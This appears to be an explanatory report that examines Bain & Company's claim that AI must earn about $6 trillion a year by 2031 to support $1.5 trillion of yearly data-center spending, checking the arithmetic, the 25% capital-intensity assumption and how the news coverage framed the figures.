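# The October 2026 warnings that AI spending far outpaces AI revenue

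## What the two October 2026 articles reported

Two technology news sites reported that companies selling artificial intelligence would need to take in about $6 trillion a year by 2031 to justify the industry's spending on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They reported that this spending is heading for $1.5 trillion a year and that sales of today's AI products are unlikely to keep up with it. Network World published Cooter (2026), *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, on 2 October, and TechRadar published Udinmwen (2026), *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse*, on 4 October.

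Both articles report the same estimate, which comes from a chapter of the annual technology report of the management consultancy Bain & Company. Cooter names Bain and links to the chapter, and TechRadar filed Udinmwen's article under Bain's name. The second article therefore adds no evidence to the first, and any mistake in Bain's reasoning affects both.

### From Bain's chapter to the headlines

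Bain released the report, the seventh in a yearly series, on Tuesday 29 September, according to Business Standard's *Bain* (2026). The relevant chapter is Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026). Less than an hour after it went online, The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, was running a Bloomberg story about it, *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). More accounts appeared the same day in Europe, India and China, and the British site ITPro published one on 1 October. Network World and TechRadar covered the story after outlets in several countries had already reported it.

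The headlines left out parts of Bain's claim. Both of Bain's figures are for 2031, but Network World's headline doesn't give the year, and neither does TechRadar's main one, "AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year, creating a huge revenue gap". Without the date, a reader will naturally compare $6 trillion with what AI earns today, whereas Bain compares it with what AI might earn in 2031. Cooter does give the year in the text of the article, and TechRadar's browser title includes "by 2031". The headline on the Bloomberg story keeps the year but drops the word "annual", so $6 trillion could be read as a total earned between now and 2031.

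Bain took one year's spending and calculated how much revenue the industry would need in that same year for the spending to be in proportion. This is simpler than a payback calculation, which adds up the cash an investment brings in each year until the total covers the original outlay. Network World's headline used "pay off", which suggests a payback calculation, but Bain didn't estimate when anyone would get their money back. "Justify", the verb in Bloomberg's headline, describes Bain's calculation more accurately.

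TechRadar also gave the article an alternative title for Apple's news app, the most extreme of the titles, which says the industry must find $6 trillion a year "or face a major collapse". Bain's warning is milder in the accounts that describe it at length. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026), describes a financing risk if demand does not catch up with construction in time. Kobie's ITPro article, *Here's how AI could pay for itself* (2026), reports Bain's view that AI can earn enough to cover its costs, with some caveats. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* explains that the $6 trillion is the revenue needed to support the expected investment, not a forecast that the industry will achieve it. The requirement does not establish what would happen if the industry missed it, and companies might collapse or just build less.

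The same alternative title describes data-center costs as "doubling every 12 months". Bain's figure is roughly every 12 to 16 months, which Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, traces to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Over four years, costs would grow sixteenfold if they doubled every 12 months, but eightfold if they doubled every 16. The figure describes the largest sites, which are growing in size as well as cost, so it does not mean that the same building costs twice as much a year later. 金融界's *咨询巨头贝恩敲响警钟：全球AI行业需实现6万亿美元年收入才能撑起数据中心“烧钱潮”* (2026) attributes some of the increase to steep price rises for chips and network equipment.

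The $6 trillion in Bain's title, "AI's $6 Trillion Buildout", is the yearly revenue that would support the construction, but the title makes it sound like the construction cost.

### Who Bain is

Bain & Company advises businesses, including technology companies deciding what to build and how to sell it, and investment firms deciding what to buy and finance. (Bain Capital, an investment firm that former Bain partners set up in the 1980s, is a separate business.) Bain & Company's annual technology report is free to read and serves partly to show those customers what the firm knows.

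Bain has a commercial interest in the subject, though that gives it little reason to be pessimistic. Bain & Company's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) introduces AI as "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes" and presents funding the buildout as one of several hard problems for executives to solve. Bain & Company's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026), published three weeks earlier, covers the years to 2035 and attributes 75% of the opportunity and disruption to innovation and shifts in competition rather than productivity gains. The chapter on the buildout has much the same message, that making existing employees more productive will not be enough and that AI companies must find new things to sell. A consultancy can help its customers follow this advice, which is a reason to look closely at the revenue forecasts. It is a poor reason to dismiss the $6 trillion figure,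 which comes from so few numbers that anyone can check the arithmetic.

Most accounts quoted David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology, media and telecommunications practice. In the statement that Dina reproduces, Crawford called the current debate "fixated on employee productivity" and put the revenue needed beyond productivity gains in the trillions. He added that AI infrastructure is being built well ahead of demand, and that paying for it would mean adding about 1% to the world economy's yearly growth rate. The "1%" must mean one percentage point, as 金融界 renders it, so that growth of 3% a year, for example, would become 4%.

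A year earlier, Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) had similarly estimated that the data centers of 2030 would require $2 trillion in annual revenue, and that revenue would fall $800 billion short. The newer estimate of required revenue is three times as large and is for 2031.

### What a data center costs and earns

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, usually in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. This measure is convenient because each chip needs a known amount of power, so the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. It is only a rough guide to how much computing a site does, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

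Kobie cites Bain's figures for the cost of such sites. Prometheus, a 600-megawatt data center that Meta built in Ohio, cost about $24 billion, or $40 billion per gigawatt. The one- to two-gigawatt sites that companies are working on now will cost $40 billion to $80 billion, which is the same rate. For 2030, Bain predicts a nine-gigawatt site costing $200 billion, or only about $22 billion per gigawatt. That drop is surprisingly large when chip prices are rising, so the $200 billion is best read as a loose estimate.

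Suppose a company builds a 100-megawatt data center. At $40 billion per gigawatt, it costs $4 billion. This is *capital expenditure*, or capex, which is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The company then rents the computers to customers for $1.6 billion a year, which is its *revenue*. It spends $0.6 billion a year on electricity, staff and repairs, which are its *running costs*.

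The equipment wears out and goes out of date, so only part of the remaining $1.0 billion is profit. Accountants spread the equipment's purchase price over the years in which it earns money, and they call each year's share *depreciation*. If everything in the example lasts five years (in reality the building will far outlast the chips), depreciation is $0.8 billion a year. *Profit* is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, or $0.2 billion a year before interest and tax.

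*Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, which is counted in the year the company pays it. The company's free cash flow is minus $4 billion in the year of construction and plus $1 billion in each of the next five years.

| Billions of dollars | Year of construction | Each of the next five years | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Running costs | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
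| Depreciation | 0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Profit | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Free cash flow | −4.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Over the data center's whole life, profit and free cash flow both total $1 billion. In any single year they can differ widely, most of all when a company is growing. If the owner starts building a second, identical site during the first site's first year of operation, the company reports a profit of $0.2 billion that year but spends $3 billion more cash than it takes in. A company can therefore report healthy profits throughout a building boom and still need to borrow.

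The example also shows that the revenue a data center or an industry needs depends on the financial test it has to meet. To break even, the data center needs $1.4 billion a year to cover its running costs and depreciation. An investor who wants a decent return will require more than that. At $1.6 billion a year, the data center recovers the original $4 billion after four years, with one year left before the equipment needs replacing. If rents fall by a quarter, to $1.2 billion, it takes in only $3 billion above its running costs over those five years, and the owner never recovers the outlay.

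Most of the spending in Bain's account comes from *hyperscalers*, companies that run very large data centers. Bain counts Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in this group. Their combined capital expenditure could reach $780 billion in 2026, nearly five times the level of three years earlier, although Kobie points out that this total includes non-AI investment. *Neoclouds* are smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. When free cash flow is negative, hyperscalers can cover much of the shortfall with money from advertising, software or online shopping, but neoclouds have little else to draw on and must borrow or sell shares.

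### The reasoning in three steps

Bain's argument starts with spending, as it expects yearly capital expenditure on AI infrastructure (data centers and the equipment in them) to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. Most accounts say spending "could" reach this level, and 金融界 presents it as a maximum, so the figure is toward the high end of what Bain thinks likely.

*Required revenue* is the revenue AI would have to earn for that spending to meet a stated test. Bain's test is that capital expenditure should be about 25% of the industry's revenue. Spending of $1.5 trillion in 2031 would therefore require about $6 trillion in revenue, while spending of $1 trillion would require about $4 trillion.

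The last figure is *expected revenue*, Bain's estimate of what AI will earn from the kinds of product already on sale to consumers and businesses. Bain puts it at $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year in 2031. Subtracting this from the requirement gives the *revenue gap*, which Open Magazine calculates as $4.2 trillion at the top of Bain's range and $4.8 trillion at the bottom. Cooter, like most of the coverage, gives only the $4.2 trillion figure, which assumes that existing products earn as much as Bain thinks they can.

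## What the $1.5 trillion a year counts

Bain estimates that companies worldwide could spend $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2031 alone. As 金融界 explains, the figure covers new data centers, extra computing capacity, and continuing upgrades to installed processors, memory and network equipment. It excludes running costs.

The upgrades could take up a large part of the total, because the computers in a data center go out of date long before the building does. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, gives AI chips a useful life of four to six years, compared with about 20 years for the building and often 25 or more for the power supply. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* estimates that 60% of AI data-center investment goes to chips and other computing hardware. Suppose the industry spends $750 billion in 2026, and 60% of that buys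 equipment that lasts five years. Replacing the equipment at the same price in 2031 would cost $450 billion, or 30% of Bain's total, without adding any capacity.

### From $780 billion to $1.5 trillion

Bain's figure of $1.5 trillion a year in 2031 implies a sharp slowdown in spending growth. If the five hyperscalers' spending reaches $780 billion in 2026, it will have grown by about 71% a year since 2023. Reaching $1.5 trillion in 2031 would then take growth of only about 14% a year. At the earlier pace, the hyperscalers would spend more than $11 trillion in 2031.

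An earlier count roughly supports the $780 billion. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), a web report from May, puts the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure at about $725 billion. That is more than the oil and gas industry invests in exploration and production, for the first time. Bain's total would leave about $55 billion for the fifth company, presumably Oracle. Hyperscalers revise their spending plans every quarter, though, so a total from May can't confirm one from September. Galileo Research also puts the four companies' spending 77% above its 2025 level, so the slowdown that Bain's figure implies had not started by 2026.

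The 14% is only a rough guide, because the two totals count different things. The $780 billion covers only five companies and includes non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses. The $1.5 trillion covers only AI infrastructure but includes all other buyers, such as neoclouds and Chinese technology companies. Taking the warehouses out of the 2026 figure would raise the growth rate, and adding the other buyers would lower it. Leasing also makes the totals harder to compare. According to the property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, hyperscalers lease some of their data centers and build others. When a hyperscaler leases a building, the landlord pays for the construction, so the cost may be missing from the hyperscaler's capital expenditure.

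Lee and Greenbaum avoid this problem by using one definition throughout. In their baseline, worldwide spending on chips, data centers and power for AI grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, an average of about 16% a year. Bain's figure of $780 billion is close to their 2026 number largely by coincidence, since it covers all spending by five companies. The baseline totals $7.6 trillion over the six years. Steady 16% growth would give only about $6.9 trillion, so the projected spending must rise faster at first and then level off.

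To build the baseline, Lee and Greenbaum start with Wall Street's estimates of future data-center sales at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. They assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing, use that share to calculate a total for chips, and then work out how much building space and power the chips will need. They don't estimate demand for AI, and they describe the result as a scenario, not a forecast.

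ServerNews' *К 2031 году ИИ-индустрия должна приносить $6 трлн ежегодно* (2026) mentions a similar forecast from the research firm Omdia, of $1.6 trillion by 2030. Three organizations have therefore arrived at nearly the same number, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because such forecasts all rely on plans announced by the hyperscalers and their suppliers. If those plans change, all three numbers will probably change together.

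### What the gigawatts cost

Bain also models data-center construction, starting from capacity. Dina reports that the model projects spending of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, which would almost triple the world's capacity in five years. That is $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt, and $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year.

The bottom of this range fits the $1.5 trillion well. If yearly spending started at $780 billion in 2026 and grew by 14% a year, it would total about $5.2 trillion by the end of 2030. The top of the range is harder to fit, because reaching $6.5 trillion from the same start would require spending to average more than $1.4 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030 and then hardly grow in 2031.

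Lee and Greenbaum publish enough of their assumptions for readers to check the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of a site's power, so a one-gigawatt data center has 833 megawatts left for computers. Each AI chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 3,000 watts and costs $80,500. The site can therefore run about 278,000 chips, at a cost of $22.4 billion. The building, at $15 million per megawatt, adds $15 billion, and a new power supply, at $2,500 per kilowatt, adds $2.5 billion. The total is $39.9 billion, close to the $40 billion per gigawatt that Bain's figures give for Meta's Prometheus site.

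McKinsey's central estimate is also close, at $5.2 trillion for 125 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, or about $42 billion per gigawatt. JLL's estimate is lower, at up to $3 trillion for nearly 100 gigawatts added worldwide between 2026 and 2030, or $30 billion per gigawatt. But JLL counts data centers of every kind and expects AI to account for only half of their workload by 2030. The computers in ordinary data centers are much cheaper, which could explain the difference.

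Forecasters disagree more about how many gigawatts companies will build. McKinsey's scenarios alone range from 78 gigawatts, costing $3.7 trillion, to 205 gigawatts, costing $7.9 trillion. Most of the uncertainty in Bain's figure probably also comes from the number of gigawatts.

The growth of individual sites is a poor guide to the growth of the total. Epoch AI's doubling time of 12 to 16 months for the largest sites amounts to growth of 68% to 100% a year. At 14% a year, total spending would take more than five years to double. Both rates can hold for a while if the largest sites take a growing share of the money.

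Bain seems to expect this to continue. According to 金融界, Bain says today's leading sites are approaching one gigawatt. Bain predicts a nine-gigawatt site for the end of 2030, which would require doubling about every 16 months, so the forecast looks like Epoch AI's trend extended for another four years. The trend can't go on much longer than that. If spending grows by 14% a year, Bain's $200 billion site would already cost about 15% of what the whole world spends in 2030, although its owner would spread the cost over several years.

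### Gartner's $1.5 trillion and other totals

A year before Bain's report, the research firm Gartner published an unrelated figure of nearly $1.5 trillion for AI spending in 2025. Gartner (2025) counted everything that people and companies buy under the heading of AI. Smartphones that can run generative AI made up $298 billion, more than the $268 billion for AI servers, and AI PCs made up $90 billion. Consulting and other services added $283 billion, and software about $300 billion. Udinmwen's headline refers only to "AI spending", so a reader who remembered Gartner's figure might reasonably think that spending had already reached $1.5 trillion.

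Four months later, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.52 trillion for 2026 and raised its 2025 total to $1.76 trillion. The new table has a line for "AI infrastructure", which is $1.37 trillion in 2026 and $1.75 trillion in 2027. This category is much broader than data centers, so although the 2027 figure exceeds Bain's figure for 2031, the two are not directly comparable. AI servers make up 17% of all AI spending in 2026, or about $430 billion, less than a third of the infrastructure line. The table no longer lists phones and PCs separately, and Gartner has probably moved them into infrastructure.

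IDC (2026), another research firm, puts AI infrastructure spending much lower, at $487 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion by 2029. If computing hardware is about 60% of a data center's cost, as McKinsey estimates, then about $460 billion of Lee and Greenbaum's $765 billion would be hardware. IDC's 2026 figure is close to that, so it probably leaves out buildings and power.

| Estimate | What it counts | 2026 | Later year |
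|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, hyperscalers | All capital expenditure by five companies | $780 billion | |
| Bain, AI infrastructure | Data centers, added computing and upgrades, worldwide | | $1.5 trillion (2031) |
| Lee and Greenbaum | Chips, data centers and power for AI, worldwide | $765 billion | $1.6 trillion (2031) |
| IDC | AI infrastructure, probably computing equipment only | $487 billion | Over $1 trillion (2029) |
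| Gartner | All AI products and services | $2.52 trillion | $3.34 trillion (2027) |

### What could make the figure too low

Any error in the spending forecast becomes four times as large in Bain's required revenue.

Bain's record suggests that the forecast could be too low. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) estimated that the industry might need to spend $500 billion a year on new data centers by 2030. A year later, Bain expects three times as much for 2031. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, since the newer estimate also includes upgrades. Even so, five companies are on course to spend well over $500 billion in 2026, probably mostly on AI.

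The capacity forecast has risen too. Bain's *Next phase of data center growth to be more disciplined* (October 2025) projected that demand for data-center capacity would double to 163 gigawatts by 2030. Adding 150 gigawatts to the 2025 level of about 80 would bring the total to about 230. Bain's updated *AI Data Center Forecast* (June 2026) describes the minimum level of likely demand as rising.

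Construction could also become more expensive. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that, excluding the computers, an ordinary cloud data center used to cost about $10 million per megawatt and a new AI site costs $15 million to $20 million. At $20 million, the one-gigawatt site in the calculation above would cost about $45 billion instead of $40 billion. Over 150 gigawatts, that would add $750 billion. Owners may also have to rebuild sooner than planned. Some developers are finding that sites they designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

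### What could make it too high

Electricity is the most obvious constraint. The insurance broker Howden found that data centers' demand for power is growing by 19% a year, while the grid is growing by 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). JLL says a new site can wait more than four years for a grid connection. Transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level a site can use, take more than three years to arrive, according to Galileo Research.

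Many developers plan to build their own gas-fired power plants instead of relying on the grid, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Lee and Greenbaum point out that this usually costs more than a grid connection but has little effect on total spending, because power is a small part of the cost. In the one-gigawatt example, power accounted for $2.5 billion of the $40 billion. A power shortage matters much more if it stops a company from building at all.

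Some evidence suggests that plans are running ahead of construction. ServerNews cites research by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that companies were building only half of the US capacity planned for 2026 and had not started work on 80% of the projects due in 2028. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) also reported in July that as much as half of that year's new capacity could be late. Some of the 2028 projects may still finish on time, but others will probably never go ahead, so a forecast that added up announcements would be too high. Spending has still kept rising. In August, *Reports* (Vincent, 2026) summarized three sets of industry research and found that demand, construction and investment were still accelerating.

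Lee and Greenbaum expect shortages to delay construction without much reducing the amount that companies eventually build. Because Bain's figure is for 2031 alone, ordinary delays could increase it by pushing projects from 2029 or 2030 into that year. Long delays, however, could make investors doubt that the revenue will ever come, and companies could then cut their plans. Lee and Greenbaum think the industry is closer to ordinary delays than to such cuts, but that "the buffer is not wide".

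The effect of chip shortages on spending is similarly hard to estimate. Jefferies expects limited chip production to hold back data-center openings over the next few years. But shortages also raise chip prices, so companies might spend as much as planned and get less computing for it. When supply catches up, they could get more computing for the same money. Nvidia's gross margin on its data-center chips, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, is about 75%, so it could cut prices a long way if customers began to switch to cheaper rivals. Memory prices have risen steeply, but Lee and Greenbaum expect them to come back down as manufacturers expand, and they don't think memory will change the six-year total by much.

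### Chip life and cheaper computing

Lee and Greenbaum consider the useful life of chips the most important influence on total spending, and it could raise or lower the figure. Suppose the industry is using chips that cost $2 trillion. Replacing them would cost $400 billion a year if they last five years, $500 billion if they last four, and about $330 billion if they last six.

Nvidia releases a new design every year, and each is so much better than the last that owners have a reason to replace chips early. But an older chip can still do less demanding work. Customers pay enough to rent Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which are several generations old, to suggest a useful life of at least five or six years. Lee and Greenbaum are unsure how strong this evidence is, because AI companies are currently so short of computing power that they may be renting whatever they can get. If the shortage ends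 before 2031, rents for old chips could fall quickly.

Whether cheaper computing reduces spending depends on how much more of it customers use. If the price of computing halves and customers use twice as much, spending stays the same. If they use only 50% more, spending falls by a quarter.

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost about 18 times less to train than OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 36 times less to run. Investors worried that AI would need far fewer chips. McKinsey predicted that AI companies would spend most of the savings on more training and experiments, and hyperscaler spending has risen steeply since.

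That happened while AI companies were competing to build better models and had uses for all the computing they could get. Lee and Greenbaum suggest that customers may respond differently once most computing goes into running finished models, when companies watch their profit margins more closely and cheaper chips might just lower their bills. JLL thinks running models could overtake training as early as 2027, so this change could come well before the year of Bain's forecast.

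## How $1.5 trillion of spending becomes $6 trillion of required revenue

Bain turns its spending forecast into a revenue requirement with one division. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies will spend about $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2031.
2. An industry can sustain capital expenditure of about 25% of its revenue.
3. The revenue that supports AI infrastructure has to come from AI.
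4. AI therefore has to earn about $6 trillion in 2031, because $1.5 trillion is 25% of $6 trillion.

Other forecasters have published spending figures close to Bain's, but there is less support for the 25% ratio of spending to revenue, which makes the required revenue four times the spending. Bain's conclusion also depends on the premise that this revenue must come from AI. Hyperscalers also sell advertising, office software and groceries, and if all of that counted, the five largest would already bring in about a third of the $6 trillion.

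Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue's Gonna Come From* compares the $6 trillion with Gartner's forecast for worldwide information technology spending in 2026, which is just under $6.4 trillion. The comparison is slightly unfair because the $6 trillion is for 2031. If technology spending grew by 8% a year, it would reach about $9.4 trillion by then, and $6 trillion would be 64% of it. Some AI revenue could also come from outside technology budgets, such as fares for driverless taxis, but $6 trillion would still be an extraordinary amount for one kind of product to earn.

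### Where the 25% comes from

*Capital intensity* is capital expenditure divided by revenue in the same year. A company that has $10 billion in revenue and spends $2.5 billion on buildings and equipment has a capital intensity of 25%. It can be close to zero for software companies that rent their computers, but it needs to be much higher for companies that build power stations or phone networks.

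A company can't keep its capital intensity above its *operating cash-flow margin*, the share of revenue left after running costs, for long. If the margin is 33%, the company can spend up to 33% of its revenue on new assets without outside money. Above that, it has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. A capital intensity of 25% would leave this company 8% of its revenue for dividends, debt repayments and everything else.

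Bain took the 25% from the companies that rent out computing. According to Dina, the assumption is "in line with trends among cloud providers". Bain had used the same ratio in its 2025 estimate, and a passage that Xebec, in *[External] Analysis*, posted on a chip-industry forum describes it as an analysis of "sustainable ratios of capex to revenue for cloud service providers". The ratio therefore combines an observed pattern with a judgment that an industry can sustain it.

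金融界 adds that Bain considers the ratio ambitious but reasonable. "Ambitious" probably means that 25% is high for an industry to sustain. If so, Bain's assumption is generous to AI companies, because a lower ratio of spending to revenue would require revenue of more than $6 trillion.

### How much the ratio matters

Required revenue is spending divided by the ratio, so anyone can recalculate it with a ratio other than 25%. The table keeps spending at $1.5 trillion and subtracts Bain's expected revenue of $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion from required revenue to get the revenue gap.

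| Capital intensity | Required revenue in 2031 | Revenue gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $10 trillion | $8.2 trillion to $8.8 trillion |
| 25% (Bain) | $6 trillion | $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion |
| 35% | $4.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion |
| 50% | $3 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion |

Overestimating the ratio matters more than underestimating it by the same amount. Lowering it from 25% to 15% adds $4 trillion to the required revenue, while raising it to 35% removes only $1.7 trillion.

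A gap remains at any plausible ratio of infrastructure spending to revenue, though its size depends heavily on the ratio. Even if revenue from today's kinds of product reached the top of Bain's range, infrastructure spending would take up 83% of it. In the middle of the range, revenue and infrastructure spending would both be $1.5 trillion, leaving nothing for electricity, staff or anything else. A critic who thinks 25% is too strict can reasonably cut Bain's gap in half, but would need a different revenue or spending forecast to eliminate it.

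### What the hyperscalers spend now

The five hyperscalers' accounts provide a rough test of the 25%. Microsoft and Oracle end their financial years in the middle of the calendar year, so a fair total has to add up their quarterly figures. The figures below are rounded. Those for 2026 are estimates that use Bain's $780 billion for capital expenditure and assume the companies' combined revenue grows by 15% to 25%.

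| Year | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $160 billion | $1.3 trillion | 12% |
| 2025 | $445 billion | $1.7 trillion | 26% |
| 2026 | $780 billion | $1.95 trillion to $2.1 trillion | 37% to 40% |

These companies' capital spending was about 12% of their revenue in 2023, reached Bain's figure of 25% in about 2025 and rose well above it a year later. For $780 billion of capital spending to equal 25% of their revenue, they would need revenue of $3.1 trillion, roughly 50% more than they are likely to bring in.

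The ratios cover whole companies, including Amazon's retail business and Meta's advertising. Cloud computing needs more equipment than either, so the cloud businesses on their own must have had higher ratios. Bain's 25% is therefore believable for cloud providers before the boom, but it poorly describes how these companies behave now.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how a company can exceed the ratio. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $127.6 billion. Its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, a capital intensity of 40%. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that this was 121% of the cash from Alphabet's operations, which was about $42 billion, a margin of 33%. Capital expenditure therefore exceeded operating cash by $9.1 billion,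 or seven percent of revenue, even though Alphabet reported a large profit that quarter. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes.

The ratio will probably rise again. To meet its plan for the year, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, or 49% to 57% of third-quarter revenue. Advertisers spend more before Christmas, so the actual ratio should be somewhat lower than that.

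Most of Alphabet's income still comes from older businesses. Google Services, which includes search, brought in $96.3 billion during the quarter, about three-quarters of the total. Google Cloud brought in $30.7 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and contributed $11.1 billion of the company's $40.6 billion in operating profit. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 167% of its cloud revenue, so the cloud business could not have paid for the construction alone. (It shouldn't have to pay for all of it, since the same data centers also run Google's search engine and its Gemini app.)

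AI may be increasing the search advertising revenue that helps pay for it. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's AI investments were driving the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Revenue from search and related products rose by 12%, or about $6.8 billion, from the same quarter of 2025. Some of that increase may depend on AI, though Alphabet's accounts don't show how much. This is a problem for the premise that the revenue must come from AI products. If better AI keeps people using Google, part of the return on the data centers is ordinary advertising revenue, which a count of revenue from AI products would leave out.

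At a ratio of 25%, every $100 billion a year that older businesses contribute to AI infrastructure lowers the revenue AI needs by $400 billion. If they contributed $500 billion in 2031, AI would have to support only the other $1 trillion of spending, which would require $4 trillion of revenue. Shareholders in those businesses would presumably expect a return on the $500 billion.

### Sustaining the spending and paying it off

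Unlike a payback calculation, Bain's ratio tests whether the industry can keep spending at a certain rate. The wording Kobie quotes is "funding it sustainably".

A company can pass either test and fail the other. An advertising company could keep building data centers indefinitely without ever recovering their cost, as long as advertising brought in enough cash. A neocloud could earn a good return on each data center over its life but open new ones so quickly that it had to borrow every year. It couldn't sustain that spending if lenders stopped lending.

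The 25% ratio of capital expenditure to revenue doesn't account for margins, and even the advertising company needs a good margin to sustain it. If AI earned $6 trillion of revenue in 2031 at a 33% margin, like Alphabet's, it would have about $2 trillion before capital expenditure. Spending $1.5 trillion of that would leave $500 billion. At a 20% margin, it would have only $1.2 trillion, so the industry would be $300 billion short despite reaching Bain's target. The break-even margin is 25%. Alphabet's margin may be too optimistic for the industry as a whole, because many young AI companies spend heavily on research, staff and free users.

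A higher margin would reduce the revenue required. At 33%, revenue of about $4.5 trillion would cover the $1.5 trillion of spending with nothing left over. The extra $1.5 trillion of revenue in Bain's figure works as a safety allowance, but its size isn't based on what investors should earn. Bain's method has no *hurdle rate*, the lowest yearly return an investor will accept. Calculations that start from a required return can produce quite different totals.

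Bain's wording blurs the two tests. In the passage Kobie quotes, Bain's analysts write that "the question is whether the applications arrive in time to pay for it". A reader could fairly take this to mean that recovering the investment requires $6 trillion in revenue. That much revenue might be enough, or more than enough, depending on margins and how long the equipment lasts.

### Spending on growth

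Capital expenditure replaces worn-out equipment, which keeps this year's revenue from falling, and adds new capacity, most of which starts to earn money only after it opens. Dividing all of one year's spending by the same year's revenue ignores this difference.

The 100-megawatt data center from the earlier example illustrates the effect. It costs $4 billion, takes in $1.6 billion a year and has running costs of $0.6 billion. A more realistic assumption is that 60% of the $4 billion goes to equipment that lasts five years, and the rest to a building and power supply that last 20. Replacing them as they wear out costs an average of $0.56 billion a year. A company that owns many such sites and isn't growing therefore has a capital intensity of 35%.

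Now let the company expand at a steady rate, with each purchase starting to earn money a year later. Customers pay the same rents and every site is exactly as profitable as before, but capital intensity rises steeply:

| Yearly growth in construction | Capital intensity |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 14%, the rate implied by Bain's figures for 2026 to 2031 | 59% |
| 71%, the hyperscalers' rate from 2023 to 2026 | 185% |

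The company's operating cash-flow margin is 62.5%, so it can just about pay for growth of 14% a year out of its own income. At 71% growth, it would need enormous loans. A high ratio can therefore be a sign of either fast growth or a bad business, and an outsider who knew only the ratio couldn't tell which.

The company makes money on every site, but it fails Bain's 25% test even when it doesn't grow. It would need rents 40% higher to pass. The rents in the example are invented, so it can't prove that 25% is too strict for companies that rent out AI chips. But it suggests one reason the older cloud pattern might not fit them. A business whose main asset lasts five years has to keep replacing it, so more of its revenue will always go to new equipment.

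Separating replacement from growth spending also changes Bain's result. The earlier estimate of replacement costs was $450 billion in 2031, or 30% of the $1.5 trillion. If spending is 25% of revenue, replacement would require only $1.8 trillion of revenue that year, which is also the top of Bain's range for existing products. The remaining $1.05 trillion would pay for capacity that earns most of its revenue in 2032 and later.

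This view of the industry is more lenient, perhaps too lenient, because it applies Bain's 25% ratio only to replacement spending. The cloud providers behind that ratio were also growing, so it already allows for some expansion. Companies would also have to correctly predict demand after 2031, when they will be paying for the new capacity whether or not customers want it. Postponing the revenue requirement helps if revenue is growing quickly, but otherwise each year's construction only adds to what companies must earn later.

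### Whose revenue has to reach $6 trillion

Accounts of Bain's chapter differ on what the 25% applies to. Dina and 金融界 apply it to the industry's revenue. Cooter applies it to hyperscalers' capital expenditure and revenue, then concludes that the AI market must be worth $6 trillion. The difference matters because the companies involved sell to each other, so the same dollar can appear in several companies' revenue.

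For example, a customer might pay $100 for an AI product. The company that makes it doesn't own any data centers, so it pays $60 to a cloud provider and keeps $40 for staff, other costs and any profit. The AI company reports revenue of $100 and the cloud provider reports $60. Together they report $160, although the customer paid only $100, because both companies count the same $60.

Counting only what final customers pay avoids the double count. So does subtracting each company's payments to the others, which leaves $40 for the AI company and $60 for the cloud provider, the same $100 total. If the total also included the cloud provider's payments to the chip maker, some of the money would be counted a third time.

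If the cloud provider spends $25 of its $60 on new equipment, the industry's capital intensity depends on which revenue goes into the calculation:

| Revenue counted | Amount | Capital intensity | What customers must pay in 2031 if this revenue has to reach $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's revenue | $60 | 42% | $10 trillion |
| Payments from final customers | $100 | 25% | $6 trillion |
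| Both companies' revenue added together | $160 | 16% | $3.75 trillion |

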